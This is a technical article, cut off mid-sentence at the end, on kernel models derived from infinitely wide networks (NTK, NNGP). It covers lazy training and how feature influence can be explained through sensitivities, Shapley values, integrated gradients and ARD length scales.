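# Explaining the influence of input features in neural tangent kernels and other kernel models

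## Kernels, Gaussian processes and infinitely wide networks

An infinitely wide neural network trained in one standard way becomes a kernel model, which predicts by comparing a new input with its training examples. Can we then explain how each input feature, such as a patient's age or the brightness of a pixel, influences the predictions?

The kernel that arises in this limit is the neural tangent kernel (NTK). Some consider it less interpretable than classical kernels such as the Gaussian, which people write down directly instead of deriving from a network. Judging that view requires mathematical tools, most of which are decades older than the NTK.

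### How a kernel model predicts

A kernel is a function K(x, x′) that measures how similar two inputs are. It must be symmetric and positive semidefinite, meaning that for any inputs x₁, …, xₙ and any real numbers c₁, …, cₙ, the sum Σᵢⱼ cᵢcⱼK(xᵢ, xⱼ) is never negative. These properties guarantee that K(x, x′) is an inner product φ(x)·φ(x′), where φ transforms each input into a vector that may have infinitely many coordinates.

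The Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/γ²), equals 1 when the inputs coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth γ sets how fast it falls. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/h), uses the distance instead of its square, so it has a kink at x = x′. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) stress in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* that choosing a kernel amounts to choosing how smooth the fitted function will be.

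Kernel ridge regression turns a kernel into a predictor. Given training pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), it looks for the function f that minimizes

Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² + λ‖f‖²,

where the norm ‖f‖ comes from the kernel and grows as f gets rougher, and the penalty λ > 0 sets the price of roughness. The search runs over a space that may have infinitely many dimensions, yet the answer is a finite sum with one term per training example:

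f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ), with a = (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here K without arguments is the n × n matrix of similarities between training inputs, and y is the list of targets. The sum is finite by the representer theorem. Any candidate f can be split into a part built from K(·, x₁), …, K(·, xₙ) and a part orthogonal to all of them. The orthogonal part is zero at every training input, so it cannot improve the fit. It also adds to the norm, so the best f has no orthogonal part.

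(Conventions differ on the penalty. The formula above follows *Make the most of what you have* (2025), which sums the squared errors; Kanagawa and colleagues average them, and their solution has nλ where this one has λ.)

Multiplying out (K + λI)a = y gives aᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ. Each training example's coefficient is the model's remaining error on that example divided by the penalty λ.

A Gaussian process (GP) leads to the same predictor from probability theory. It is a probability distribution over functions whose values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian, with a kernel as the covariance. Suppose the unknown function is a draw from a GP with mean zero and covariance K, and each target is its value plus independent Gaussian noise of variance σ². Conditioning on the data gives another GP. Writing K(x, X) for the row of similarities between x and the training inputs, and K(X, x)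 for the same numbers as a column, its mean and variance at x are

mean(x) = K(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ y,

variance(x) = K(x, x) − K(x, X)(K + σ²I)⁻¹ K(X, x).

The mean is the kernel ridge predictor with λ = σ². Kernel ridge regression does not provide the variance, which depends on how well the training inputs cover the neighbourhood of x, as measured by the kernel, but not on the targets y.

Two training points are enough to see the formulas at work. Let x₁ = (1, 0) have target 1 and x₂ = (0, 1) have target 0. Take the Gaussian kernel with γ² = 2, a penalty of 0.1, and a new input x = (0.8, 0.6). The training points lie at squared distance 2 from each other, so K(x₁, x₂) = e⁻¹ ≈ 0.37. The new input lies at squared distance 0.4 from x₁ and 0.8 from x₂, which gives similarities of 0.82 and 0.67. Solving for the coefficients gives a₁ ≈ 1.02 and a₂ ≈ −0.34, and the prediction is

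1.02 × 0.82 − 0.34 × 0.67 ≈ 0.61.

The second example lowers the prediction even though its target is 0. The bump centred on x₁ would by itself give a prediction of 0.38 at x₂, and the second example's negative coefficient reduces this to 0.03. With noise variance 0.1, the GP variance at x is about 0.23, compared with 1 before any data.

The two coordinates of x entered this calculation only through the similarities 0.82 and 0.67. A coordinate can influence a kernel model's prediction only through the kernel, so the form of the kernel matters a great deal for explanation.

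### Two kernels from one wide network

Take a network with one hidden layer of m units:

f(x) = √(2/m) Σⱼ vⱼ max(0, wⱼ·x).

Hidden unit j has a weight vector wⱼ and an output weight vⱼ, and it applies the ReLU, max(0, z), to wⱼ·x. All the weights are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The factor √(2/m) sets the scale. Bietti and Bach (2020) note in *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* that it makes the first kernel below equal 1 for identical inputs of unit length.

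Before training, f(x) is a sum of m independent random terms with mean zero. By the central limit theorem its values at any finite set of inputs become jointly Gaussian as m grows, so an untrained, infinitely wide network is a draw from a Gaussian process. The covariance of that process is the NNGP kernel (for "neural network Gaussian process"). To compute it, multiply f(x) by f(x′) and average over the random weights. Products that mix two different units average to zero, because the output weights are independent with mean zero. Each vⱼ² averages to 1. What remains is twice the average of max(0, w·x) max(0, w·x′), and for inputs of unit length this depends only on u, the cosine of the angle between them:

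k₁(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π.

The second kernel comes from training. A gradient step that corrects the output at x′ changes the weights, which also changes the output at x. To first order, the change at x is proportional to the inner product of the gradients of f(x) and f(x′) with respect to the weights. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, introduced this inner product as an object of study and named it the neural tangent kernel.

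For the network above the inner product splits into a part from the output weights and a part from the hidden weights. The derivative with respect to vⱼ is √(2/m) max(0, wⱼ·x), so the output weights contribute an average over units that converges to k₁(u), the same quantity as before. The derivative with respect to wⱼ is √(2/m) vⱼx if unit j is active on x, and zero otherwise. The hidden weights therefore contribute x·x′ = u, multiplied by an average that converges to twice the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. That probability is (π − arccos u)/(2π), since a random hyperplane through the origin separates two directions with a probability proportional to the angle between them. Doubling it gives

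k₀(u) = (π − arccos u)/π,

and the whole kernel is

NTK(u) = u k₀(u) + k₁(u).

For unit-length inputs, the kernel equals 2 when they point in the same direction, 1/π ≈ 0.32 when they are perpendicular and 0 when they are opposite. For inputs of other lengths, the kernel is this value times ‖x‖‖x′‖. *Learning with Neural Tangent Kernels in Near Input Sparsity Time* (2021) proves that the NTK of a fully connected ReLU network of any depth is likewise the product of the two lengths and a function of the cosine of the angle between the inputs.

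Depth changes only that function. The recursion starts from k(u) = NTK(u) = u. Each further layer replaces NTK with NTK·k₀(k) + k₁(k), and then k with k₁(k). One round gives the two-layer formula above. Jacot and colleagues interpret the first term in the NTK update as the learning done by the lower layers and the second as the learning done by the last layer. They also proved that the limit depends only on the depth, the nonlinearity and the variance of the initial weights, not on the training data.

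The network kernels behave much like the Gaussian kernel on the two training points of the earlier example, which have unit length. The next paragraphs explain why the table uses no penalty.

| Kernel | K(x, x) | K(x₁, x₂) | K(x, x₁) | K(x, x₂) | Prediction at x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, γ² = 2 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| NNGP, k₁ | 1 | 0.32 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| NTK | 2 | 0.32 | 1.46 | 1.10 | 0.66 |

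The first and last rows of this tiny example agree to two digits by coincidence. But the procedure is the same in all three rows, and in each the model is a table of similarities and a linear solve.

Which of the network kernels governs the predictions depends on which weights one trains. Under gradient descent with very small steps on the squared error, the output at any x changes at the rate

df(x)/dt = −η Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ),

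where η is the learning rate and K is the tangent kernel. If K does not change over time, this is a linear equation with an explicit solution. Training to the end gives

f(x) = K(x, X)K⁻¹y + [f₀(x) − K(x, X)K⁻¹f₀(X)],

where f₀ is the random function that the network computed at the start. The first part is kernel ridge regression with the penalty shrunk to zero. The bracket is what remains of the random start: it vanishes at the training inputs, and over many random starts it averages to zero everywhere. So the average prediction of many infinitely wide networks is an NTK kernel regression, while any single network adds its own random remainder.

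That remainder matters for statements about uncertainty. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) showed in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that networks trained only on their output weights, with the hidden weights frozen, are samples from the GP posterior with the NNGP kernel. When all the weights are trained, the predictions still follow a Gaussian process, but in general it is not the posterior of any probabilistic model. Lee and colleagues checked this with 100 networks, each with three hidden layers of 8,192 units. The mean and spread of the outputs followed the theoretical curves and differed noticeably from the NNGP posterior. Putting the NTK into the GP variance formula therefore gives a valid Gaussian process, but not the variation among trained networks.

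### Why the kernel stays fixed, and when it does not

The explicit solution assumed that the tangent kernel stays constant during training. In a network of finite width, the kernel changes because the gradients depend on the weights, which change during training. Jacot and colleagues plotted the kernel of a four-layer network before training and after 200 steps. The kernel had visibly grown at width 500 but barely changed at width 10,000.

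*On the linearity of large non-linear models* (Liu, Zhu and Belkin, 2020) explains why the tangent kernel of a wide network stays nearly constant during training. A tangent kernel is constant exactly when the model is linear in its parameters, so its change depends on the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. Consider a network with a single input coordinate x, one hidden layer of m units, a smooth activation function σ and an output scaled by 1/√m, where only the hidden weights wⱼ are trained and the output weights vⱼ are fixed. The Hessian is diagonal, with entries vⱼσ″(wⱼx)x²/√m, and its norm shrinks like 1/√m. The gradient's entries are also of size 1/√m, but there are m of them and their squares add up, so its length does not shrink. Each weight moves by about 1/√m, and together these movements change the output by a finite amount even as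 the Hessian's norm goes to zero.

The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, but the result is similar. The kernel of a ReLU network changes mainly when hidden units switch between active and inactive on some input, and if each weight moves by about 1/√m, only a vanishing fraction of the units switch.

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) coined the name "lazy training" for this in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*. In the lazy regime, training barely moves each weight, and the network behaves throughout like its linearization around the starting point. Liu and colleagues argue that small movement does not explain this behavior. Each weight moves only a little, but the Euclidean distance between the initial and final weight vectors cannot shrink with width, because the output has to travel a finite distance to reach the targets. They attribute the linear behavior to vanishing curvature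 instead. Both sides accept that the kernel stays constant during training in standard wide networks, but they disagree about why.

"Of the standard kind" covers several conditions, and the one most often forgotten is the scaling of the weights. Suppose the sum over the m hidden units is multiplied by a general factor α(m). For suitably centred random starts, Chizat and colleagues bounded the departure from laziness by a quantity of order 1/√m + 1/(mα(m)). With α = 1/√m, both terms vanish as the network widens. With α = 1/m, the second term stays constant, and the network tends to a different infinite-width limit, the mean-field limit, in which the weights move appreciably and the hidden units change. Infinite width alone therefore does not imply a fixed kernel. Almost any smooth model, wide or not, trains lazily if its output starts at zero and is multiplied by a large enough constant.

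Whether the kernel stays constant also depends on the architecture. Liu and colleagues showed that the kernel keeps changing, however wide the network, if a nonlinear function is applied to the final output, and that a narrow "bottleneck" layer between wide ones generally has the same effect. Depth must also stay small relative to width. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2025) cites earlier work in which the kernel fluctuates heavily from one random start to the next when the ratio of depth to width is large.

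Lee and colleagues proved that, for the squared loss, gradient descent keeps a network of width m within order 1/√m of its linearization throughout training if the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the NTK matrix on the training set. The proof also requires λ_min to be positive and the training set to stay fixed as the width goes to infinity. In their experiments, the gap between the network and its linearization grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width.

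The loss function causes the most trouble in practice, because classifiers are usually trained with cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy with ordinary labels reaches zero only when the outputs go to infinity, so the weights never converge. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, proved that as training time grows, the tangent kernel of a network of any finite width diverges from the limiting NTK on the training samples, and that greater width does not reduce the gap. This is compatible with the theorem of Jacot and colleagues, in which the kernel stays constant over a fixed training time as the width goes to infinity.

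Plenk, Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel for Classification*, found two ways to restore the fixed kernel. One adds a penalty (β/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² on the distance of the weights θ from their starting values θ₀. The other needs no penalty, but gives every class a strictly positive target probability, as the common practice of label smoothing does. With the penalty, the trained predictor is approximately

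f(x) = f₀(x) + (1/β) Σᵢ K(x, xᵢ)(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ),

where pᵢ is the target probability vector for example i and p̂ᵢ is the vector that the trained model assigns. There is no longer a closed formula for the coefficients, since p̂ᵢ depends on f itself. But the prediction is still a weighted sum of similarities to the training examples, and as in kernel ridge regression each weight is a leftover error divided by a penalty. A method that needs only that form thus carries over from regression to regularized classification.

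The evidence is mixed on how often real networks meet these conditions. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network, 1,024 channels wide, on the 50,000 training images of the CIFAR-10 dataset with squared loss, and the network's linearization tracked it closely. Chizat and colleagues found that convolutional networks commonly used for image recognition could be far from lazy, and that pushing them into the lazy regime lowered their accuracy. An explanation of an NTK model therefore explains a particular network only if that network was close to lazy, which has to be checked for each network.

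### Input features and learned features

Much of the dispute over the NTK depends on the meaning of "feature", which this literature uses in two senses. An input feature is one coordinate of the input, such as age, income or a pixel. A learned feature is a quantity that a trained model computes internally and uses for its output, such as the activation of a hidden unit that responds to edges in an image.

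Researchers who write that the lazy regime has no "feature learning" are referring to the features that hidden units learn, not to input features. As the width grows, each hidden unit responds to inputs after training almost exactly as it did at its random start, though St-Arnaud and colleagues dispute that the small changes in the units add up to nothing over a whole layer. Input features can still influence the prediction even though, in the limit, no individual hidden unit has learned anything. The NTK predictor is an explicit function of the coordinates of x, so one can vary a coordinate and compute how the prediction changes. In the two-point example, lowering the second coordinate of the new input from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the NTK prediction from 0.66 to 0.73.

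The term "feature" can also cause confusion because kernel theory uses "feature vector" for φ(x), the transformed input whose inner products give the kernel. For the Gaussian kernel, φ(x) has infinitely many coordinates, and nobody tries to interpret them. For the NTK, φ(x) is the gradient of the network's output with respect to its weights at random initialization, with one entry per weight. Lee and colleagues call these gradients the features of the linearized network, but they are not coordinates of the input, and the network did not learn them from data.

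## What it means to explain a feature's influence

The view that the NTK is hard to interpret appears in *Probabilistic and reinforced mining of association rules* (Huang, 2025). Association rule mining searches records such as supermarket receipts for rules like {bread} → {milk}, meaning that baskets with bread often contain milk too. Huang does this with a Gaussian process. Each item has a vector of features, such as size, colour and price, and a hidden number z. The item is in the basket if z is positive. The hidden numbers are jointly Gaussian, and a kernel computes the covariance between two items' hidden numbers from their feature vectors.

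Huang tries several kernels, including the NTK of a ReLU network with one hidden layer, and names two drawbacks of the NTK. The first is the computation it requires. The second is that NTKs "offer reduced interpretability compared to traditional kernels", which makes it harder to explain how item features influence the rules. Huang supports the second claim only by saying that all neural network methods share this weakness, and cites no source for it.

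### What Huang's experiments show

The experiments do not test the claim. Huang recorded running time, memory, the number of frequent itemsets (sets of items that often occur together) and the number of rules. Huang also lists "interpretation" as a criterion, but uses it to mean finding patterns that people can understand and act on, and reports no score for it for the individual kernels. Huang ran the NTK on only one dataset, which had ten artificial items with random numbers as features, so there was little to explain. The NTK's rules are also noisy, and one has a reported confidence of 5.5, although confidence is a conditional probability and cannot exceed 1.

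At the lowest threshold, the Gaussian kernel (Huang's "RBF kernel") produced 54,036 rules and the NTK produced 1,485. The probability that two items are both in the basket suggests why. If their hidden numbers have correlation ρ, this probability is 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π). Huang's Gaussian kernel is exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)), with a fitted length scale ℓ of about 6.7. Two vectors of ten standard normal features typically lie at a squared distance of about 20, which gives ρ ≈ 0.80 and a probability of 0.40. Under the NTK, the correlation is NTK(u)/2, where u is the cosine of the angle between the feature vectors. Two random vectors are perpendicular on average, so ρ ≈ 0.16 and the probability is about 0.28. The Gaussian kernel produces more rules because nearly every combination of items counts as frequent (1,013 of the 1,023 possible ones), but the number of rules has no bearing on how well anyone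 can explain the kernels.

The calculation shows that, for a pair of items, both kernels give an explicit formula for the influence of the features. The Gaussian kernel depends only on the distance between the feature vectors, and the NTK only on the angle between them. Huang has a point here, because the Gaussian kernel, unlike the NTK, is a product of one factor for each feature. A wider gap in price therefore lowers the correlation by a factor that does not depend on size or colour.

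But Huang's Gaussian kernel has one length scale for all ten features, so its fitted value cannot show that price matters more than colour. The same section of the paper presents another network kernel, the NNGP kernel for a network with error function activation, which has a separate variance σᵢ² for the weights on each input feature. Huang describes σᵢ² as setting the feature's relevance. This is the only kernel Huang tested whose formula has a relevance parameter for each feature, and it comes from an infinitely wide network.

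### Kernels as transparent models and as black boxes

Chen, He and Su (2020) make nearly the opposite claim in *Label-Aware Neural Tangent Kernel*. They write that kernel methods "are easier to interpret than highly non-linear NNs" because these methods are linear in the feature space, which contains the transformed inputs φ(x) rather than quantities like age or price. They hope that a kernel imitating a network would make it easier to build tools such as prediction intervals. They too assert their claim without testing it.

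In *NFT-K*, Alemohammad, Babaei and colleagues (2021) argue that the NTK's similarity matrix makes the relationship between a network's input and output easier to interpret. Their experiments examine layers, combining one NTK per layer and learning a weight for each pair of layer and class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, a ten-layer version reached 97.25% accuracy, and only the first layer had a non-zero weight for the digit 2. These weights give information about the network's depth, but they don't show which pixels led the model to classify an image as a 2.

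In a more recent example from genetics, *Neural Tangent Kernels for Complex Genetic Risk Prediction* (Ge and Lu, 2025) reports that the NTK "generates interpretable results". Ge and Lu model a trait as the sum of known effects such as age, a genetic part with covariance σ_g²K, and noise with variance σ_e². They use the two fitted variances to estimate heritability, the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genes, as a single number for all the genetic variants together. They also use the same kernel in ridge regression, choosing the penalty by cross-validation, and describe that version as less interpretable. They note that the two versions make identical predictions when the penalty equals σ_e²/σ_g². "Interpretable" here therefore describes a by-product of one fitting procedure, since the kernel and the predictor can be the same in both.

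Papers also differ on whether classical kernels are interpretable. Butler, Feng and Djurić (2024), in *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes*, give "deep neural networks and kernel machines" as examples of black boxes, but they list kernel machines with automatic relevance determination, which gives each feature its own length scale, among the inherently interpretable models. Groenen and Greenacre (2025), in *Interpretable Kernels*, make no such exception. They discuss the Gaussian and polynomial kernels and complain that, in the way people now use kernels, "the interpretation in terms of the original features is lost".

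These papers disagree partly because some compare kernels with networks and others compare kernels with linear models. The rest of the disagreement is over what "interpret" means.

### Five questions about influence

*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) distinguishes between attributing a model's output to the input features, to the training data and to the model's components. For kernel regression, *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) similarly distinguishes between explaining a prediction through individual training examples and splitting it into contributions from features. For kernel models, it also helps to ask about the kernel itself and about the slope of the fitted function.

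The two-point example from the previous section, with its Gaussian-kernel prediction of 0.61 at x = (0.8, 0.6), has an answer to each.

| Question | Kind of answer | Answer in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs can the kernel use? | A property of K, known before any targets | Both coordinates, on equal terms |
| How sensitive is the fitted function to an input? | A slope at a point | +0.35 and −0.59 |
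| How does one prediction divide among the inputs? | Shares of the difference from a baseline prediction | +0.44 and −0.25, compared with the input (0, 0) |
| Which training examples produced the prediction? | The terms aᵢK(x, xᵢ) | +0.84 from x₁ and −0.23 from x₂ |
| What does the model compute internally? | Learned features, if there are any | Only similarities and their weighted sum |

Swapping the two coordinates in both arguments leaves this kernel unchanged, so nothing in the kernel distinguishes one coordinate from the other. But the prediction rises with the first coordinate and falls with the second because of the targets, which are not part of the kernel. The kernel alone is therefore not enough to determine how a feature influences the predictions.

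We can split a prediction by training example with any kernel, including the NTK. This split may be what Alemohammad and colleagues have in mind when they praise the matrix of similarities. A patient could learn from it which earlier patients the prediction relied on, but not whether age or blood pressure mattered.

Huang's phrase about how item features influence the rules could refer to the kernel, to sensitivity or to how a single result is divided among the features. A model can do badly on one of these and well on another. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define interpretability as the extent to which a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. They define attribution more narrowly, as dividing one prediction among the features. By these definitions, an NTK model could be less interpretable than a Gaussian-kernel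 model even if its predictions were just as easy to divide among the features.

### Sensitivity, Shapley values and integrated gradients

The sensitivity of f to feature i at the input x is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ. For a kernel model it is

∂f(x)/∂xᵢ = Σₙ aₙ ∂K(x, xₙ)/∂xᵢ,

so anyone who can differentiate the kernel can compute it. It depends on the unit of measurement (a slope per year of age is twelve times the slope per month), and it describes only small changes. Take f(x) = min(x, 1) at x = 3. The slope is zero, although the prediction would drop from 1 to 0 if x fell to 0.

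Attribution methods explain larger changes by comparing the prediction at x with the prediction at a baseline x̃. Most methods require completeness, meaning that the features' shares add up to f(x) − f(x̃). Butler and colleagues start from the linear model f(x) = w·x, where the natural share of feature i is wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ). There are several ways to extend this to nonlinear functions, and they give different shares.

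The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint profit among players. Let v(S) be the prediction when only the features in the set S are known. With d features in all, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over all sets S that do not contain i. The second bracket is the change in the prediction when feature i joins the set. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i in a random order. So φᵢ is the average change that feature i makes when the features arrive one at a time in random order.

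Two features can become known in only two orders. In the example, an unknown coordinate takes the value 0. The prediction is then 0.41 with neither coordinate known, 0.85 with only the first, 0.20 with only the second and 0.61 with both. The first coordinate adds 0.44 if it becomes known first and 0.41 if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, is 0.42. The second coordinate changes the prediction by −0.21 or −0.24, so its Shapley value is −0.23. Apart from rounding, the two Shapley values add up to the total change in the prediction, 0.61 − 0.41.

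Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula has four properties together. The shares add up to the total, interchangeable features get equal shares, a feature that never changes v gets nothing, and the shares are linear in v. But the theorem takes v as given, and for a prediction model there is no obvious v, since most models cannot run with an input missing. Setting a missing feature to a fixed baseline value, as above, is one option. Sarpong and Commey describe two others that average over data:

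- Interventional removal fills in the missing features with values from the data, ignoring the values of the known ones: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X′)], where X′ stands for the filled-in features.
- Observational removal, which they call conditional, uses only values that go with the known ones: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S].

Suppose we know a person's height but not their weight. Interventional removal may pair a very tall person's height with a small child's weight, while observational removal averages over the weights of people of that height. The two methods agree in general only when the features are independent.

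Integrated gradients avoids removing features. It moves the input along a straight line from the baseline to x and adds up the effect of each feature on the way:

φᵢ = (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f(x̃ + t(x − x̃))/∂xᵢ dt.

The integral is the average slope along the line, and it takes the place of the weight wᵢ in a linear model. Completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the input, because the fundamental theorem of line integrals states that the integral of a function's gradient along a path equals the difference between the function's values at the endpoints. Butler and colleagues cite proofs that seven conditions single out the straight line for continuously differentiable functions, but Sarpong and Commey object that such proofs fix the path and the class of attributions in advance. In the example, integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives the shares in the table, 0.44 and −0.25, which are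 close but not equal to the Shapley values.

### Two hard cases

Products of features are difficult for every method that gives each feature a single number. Sarpong and Commey give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). Compared with (0, 0), both integrated gradients and the Shapley value assign ½ to each feature. Compared with (1, 0), integrated gradients assigns 0 to the first feature and 1 to the second, because only the second has changed. Both answers are valid because they explain changes from different starting points.

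The product x₁x₂ and the average (x₁ + x₂)/2 have the same value at (1, 1) and the same attributions from (0, 0), ½ for each feature. The attributions alone therefore can't distinguish the two functions, even though dropping x₂ to 0 lowers the average to ½ and the product to 0. Slopes don't account for the change in the product either. At (1, 1) its slope is 1 in each feature, which adds up to twice the actual change from (0, 0), and at (0, 0) both slopes are zero. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can also disagree on interactions. For x₁²x₂, integrated gradients from (0, 0) gives ⅔ and ⅓, while the Shapley value still gives ½ and ½.

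A different problem is that, when inputs are near-duplicates, Shapley values with observational removal can credit an input the model does not use. Suppose a model uses only the first of two inputs, f(x) = x₁, and the inputs are jointly Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ. At (1, 1), sensitivity, integrated gradients from (0, 0) and the Shapley value with interventional removal all give 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂. With observational removal, knowing that x₂ = 1 raises the expected value of x₁ to ρ, so v({2}) = ρ, and the Shapley values are 1 − ρ/2 and ρ/2. At a correlation of 0.98 these are 0.51 and 0.49, so the unused input gets nearly half the credit. This does not violate Shapley's conditions, because x₂ changes v even though it does not change f.

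The right result depends on the purpose. An auditor who wants to know whether a model uses a forbidden input needs the answer 1 and 0. Observational removal is better for someone who will see only some of the inputs and wants to know what they reveal about the prediction. However, interventional removal evaluates f at combinations that rarely occur, such as x₁ = 1 with x₂ = −1. These can lie far from all training examples, where the prediction of a Gaussian-kernel model returns to zero regardless of the data, so the attribution partly reflects the choice of kernel.

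If the two inputs are equal in every training example, many kernel models would not learn f(x) = x₁. With the NTK or a Gaussian kernel with one length scale, swapping the two inputs of a new example leaves its similarities to all training examples unchanged, so the fitted function must treat the two inputs alike. When the example's two inputs are equal, and the baseline's are too, each input gets the same attribution. A model that uses only x₁ could make the same predictions on every example with equal inputs and have different attributions, so we cannot tell from the data which input matters.

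### The argument behind the claim

Huang gives a conclusion without an argument. The most natural way to fill it in has three premises:

1. With a classical kernel, we can read off how each input feature influences the predictions.
2. With the NTK, we cannot.
3. Without such a reading, we cannot explain the influence of features, or only with more difficulty.

The first premise is true of the linear kernel, where the predictor is w·x and the weights can be inspected, but not of the Gaussian kernel that Huang used. It would be more plausible if each feature had its own length scale, which is the case where Butler and colleagues call kernel machines interpretable.

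Groenen and Greenacre try to interpret any kernel model by rewriting its predictions on the training examples as a linear combination Xγ of the original features, where X is the matrix of training inputs. They prove that this is exact when there are at least as many features as training examples and X has full rank. But in that case any list of numbers, one for each training example, can be written as Xγ, so the exactness does not show that the fitted function is linear. A Gaussian-kernel predictor is still curved between the training examples. With fewer features than examples, the rewriting is only approximate, and they measure how much of the kernel matrix it captures. The method needs only X and the kernel matrix, so it applies to the NTK as well as the Gaussian kernel.

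The second premise has to rest on the NTK's formula, for instance on the formula not factoring into one term for each feature. It cannot rest on the NTK's origin in a network, because Huang's error-function kernel also comes from a network and has a relevance parameter for every feature.

The strong version of the third premise is false. Sensitivities, Shapley values and integrated gradients are defined by the fitted function, whatever kernel produced it, although derivatives need some care at the ReLU's kinks. Inspecting the kernel would not be enough to explain a feature's influence, since opposite slopes can arise under a symmetric kernel, as shown earlier. The weaker version, that explanation becomes more difficult, could still be true. Butler and colleagues derive exact formulas for the integrated gradients of a Gaussian-kernel model. If no comparable formulas existed for the NTK, its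 integrated gradients would be harder to compute, but they would still be defined.

A satisfactory explanation should first specify which of the five questions it answers and what baseline or removal method it uses. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of such assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. An explanation of what the model uses must assign zero to any input that f does not depend on, which rules out observational removal. If an explanation divides a prediction among the inputs, the shares should add up, and it should report interactions separately so that readers can distinguish a product from an average. A satisfactory explanation should also let people predict what the model will do when an input changes, because they can check this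 by running the model.

Attributions explain a model's predictions, and they support causal conclusions about the world only under assumptions about how the data arose. For example, a model's predicted risk may fall with income even if giving a patient money would not lower the risk.

Huang compares the two kernels, so both must be judged by the same standard. A fair test would use synthetic data in which the true influence of each feature is known, fit a Gaussian-kernel model and an NTK model that predict about equally well, and measure how accurately the same method recovers those influences from each model and how much computation it needs. Huang's experiments did not include such a test.

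## Reading relevance from the parameters of classical kernels

Some classical kernels lead to a formula with a separate term for every input feature, while others have no parameter that refers to any particular feature. Yet the case against the NTK is based on the assumption that we can read off how each feature influences the predictions when we use a classical kernel.

### Linear, polynomial and Gaussian kernels

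The linear kernel, K(x, x′) = x·x′, fits the assumption best. Its predictor Σᵢ aᵢ x·xᵢ equals w·x with w = Σᵢ aᵢxᵢ, so each feature has one weight. In the two-point example, where the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) have targets 1 and 0 and the penalty is 0.1, the weights are 0.91 and 0, so the prediction rises by 0.91 per unit of the first coordinate and does not depend on the second.

The polynomial kernel leads to a longer formula. For two inputs and degree 2,

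(1 + x·x′)² = 1 + 2x₁x′₁ + 2x₂x′₂ + x₁²x′₁² + x₂²x′₂² + 2x₁x₂x′₁x′₂,

so the predictor is a combination of the monomials 1, x₁, x₂, x₁², x₂² and x₁x₂. Fitting it to the same two points gives

f(x) = 0.20 + 0.52x₁ − 0.13x₂ + 0.26x₁² − 0.06x₂².

The product x₁x₂ drops out because each training input has a zero coordinate. This formula shows how the prediction depends on x₁. But the number of monomials grows quickly, and a degree-3 kernel on 100 input features has 176,851.

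A Gaussian kernel with one length scale, like Huang's, has no parameters for individual features. Rotating all the inputs together preserves the distances between them, so it doesn't change the kernel's predictions. Only a feature's unit of measurement can give it more weight than the others. If we record height in millimetres instead of metres, height will dominate the distances.

### One length scale for each feature

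Automatic relevance determination (ARD), which MacKay and Neal first developed for neural networks, gives each feature its own length scale ℓⱼ:

K(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−½ Σⱼ (xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/ℓⱼ²).

The amplitude σ_f² sets the overall size of the function's variation. The kernel multiplies σ_f² by one factor exp(−(xⱼ − x′ⱼ)²/(2ℓⱼ²)) for each feature. As ℓⱼ grows, this factor tends to 1 for any two inputs, so the similarity depends less and less on feature j. Users of ARD therefore read 1/ℓⱼ as the relevance of feature j.

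They usually choose the length scales by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability density that the GP assigns to the observed targets after averaging over all functions. With C = K + σ²I, where σ² is the noise variance, its logarithm is

log p(y) = −½ yᵀC⁻¹y − ½ log det C − (n/2) log 2π.

The first term measures how well the kernel accounts for the targets. The second penalises flexibility. A kernel that allows many different functions has to spread its probability over many possible data sets, which leaves less for the data we have. Lengthening a length scale makes the training inputs more similar and never increases det C, so the second term always favours longer length scales, and only the first can favour shorter ones.

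Two observations that differ only in feature j show how the fit and penalty terms compete. The amplitude is 1, the noise variance is 0.1, and k is the factor for feature j, which goes from 0 to 1 as ℓⱼ grows. If both targets are 1, the log marginal likelihood without its constant rises from −1.00 at k = 0 to 0.30 at k = 1, so the best length scale is infinite. If the targets are 1 and −1, the penalty term still improves by 0.88, but the fit term falls by 9.09. A short length scale lets the model attribute the difference in the targets to the difference in feature j.

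With more data, an optimizer follows the gradient

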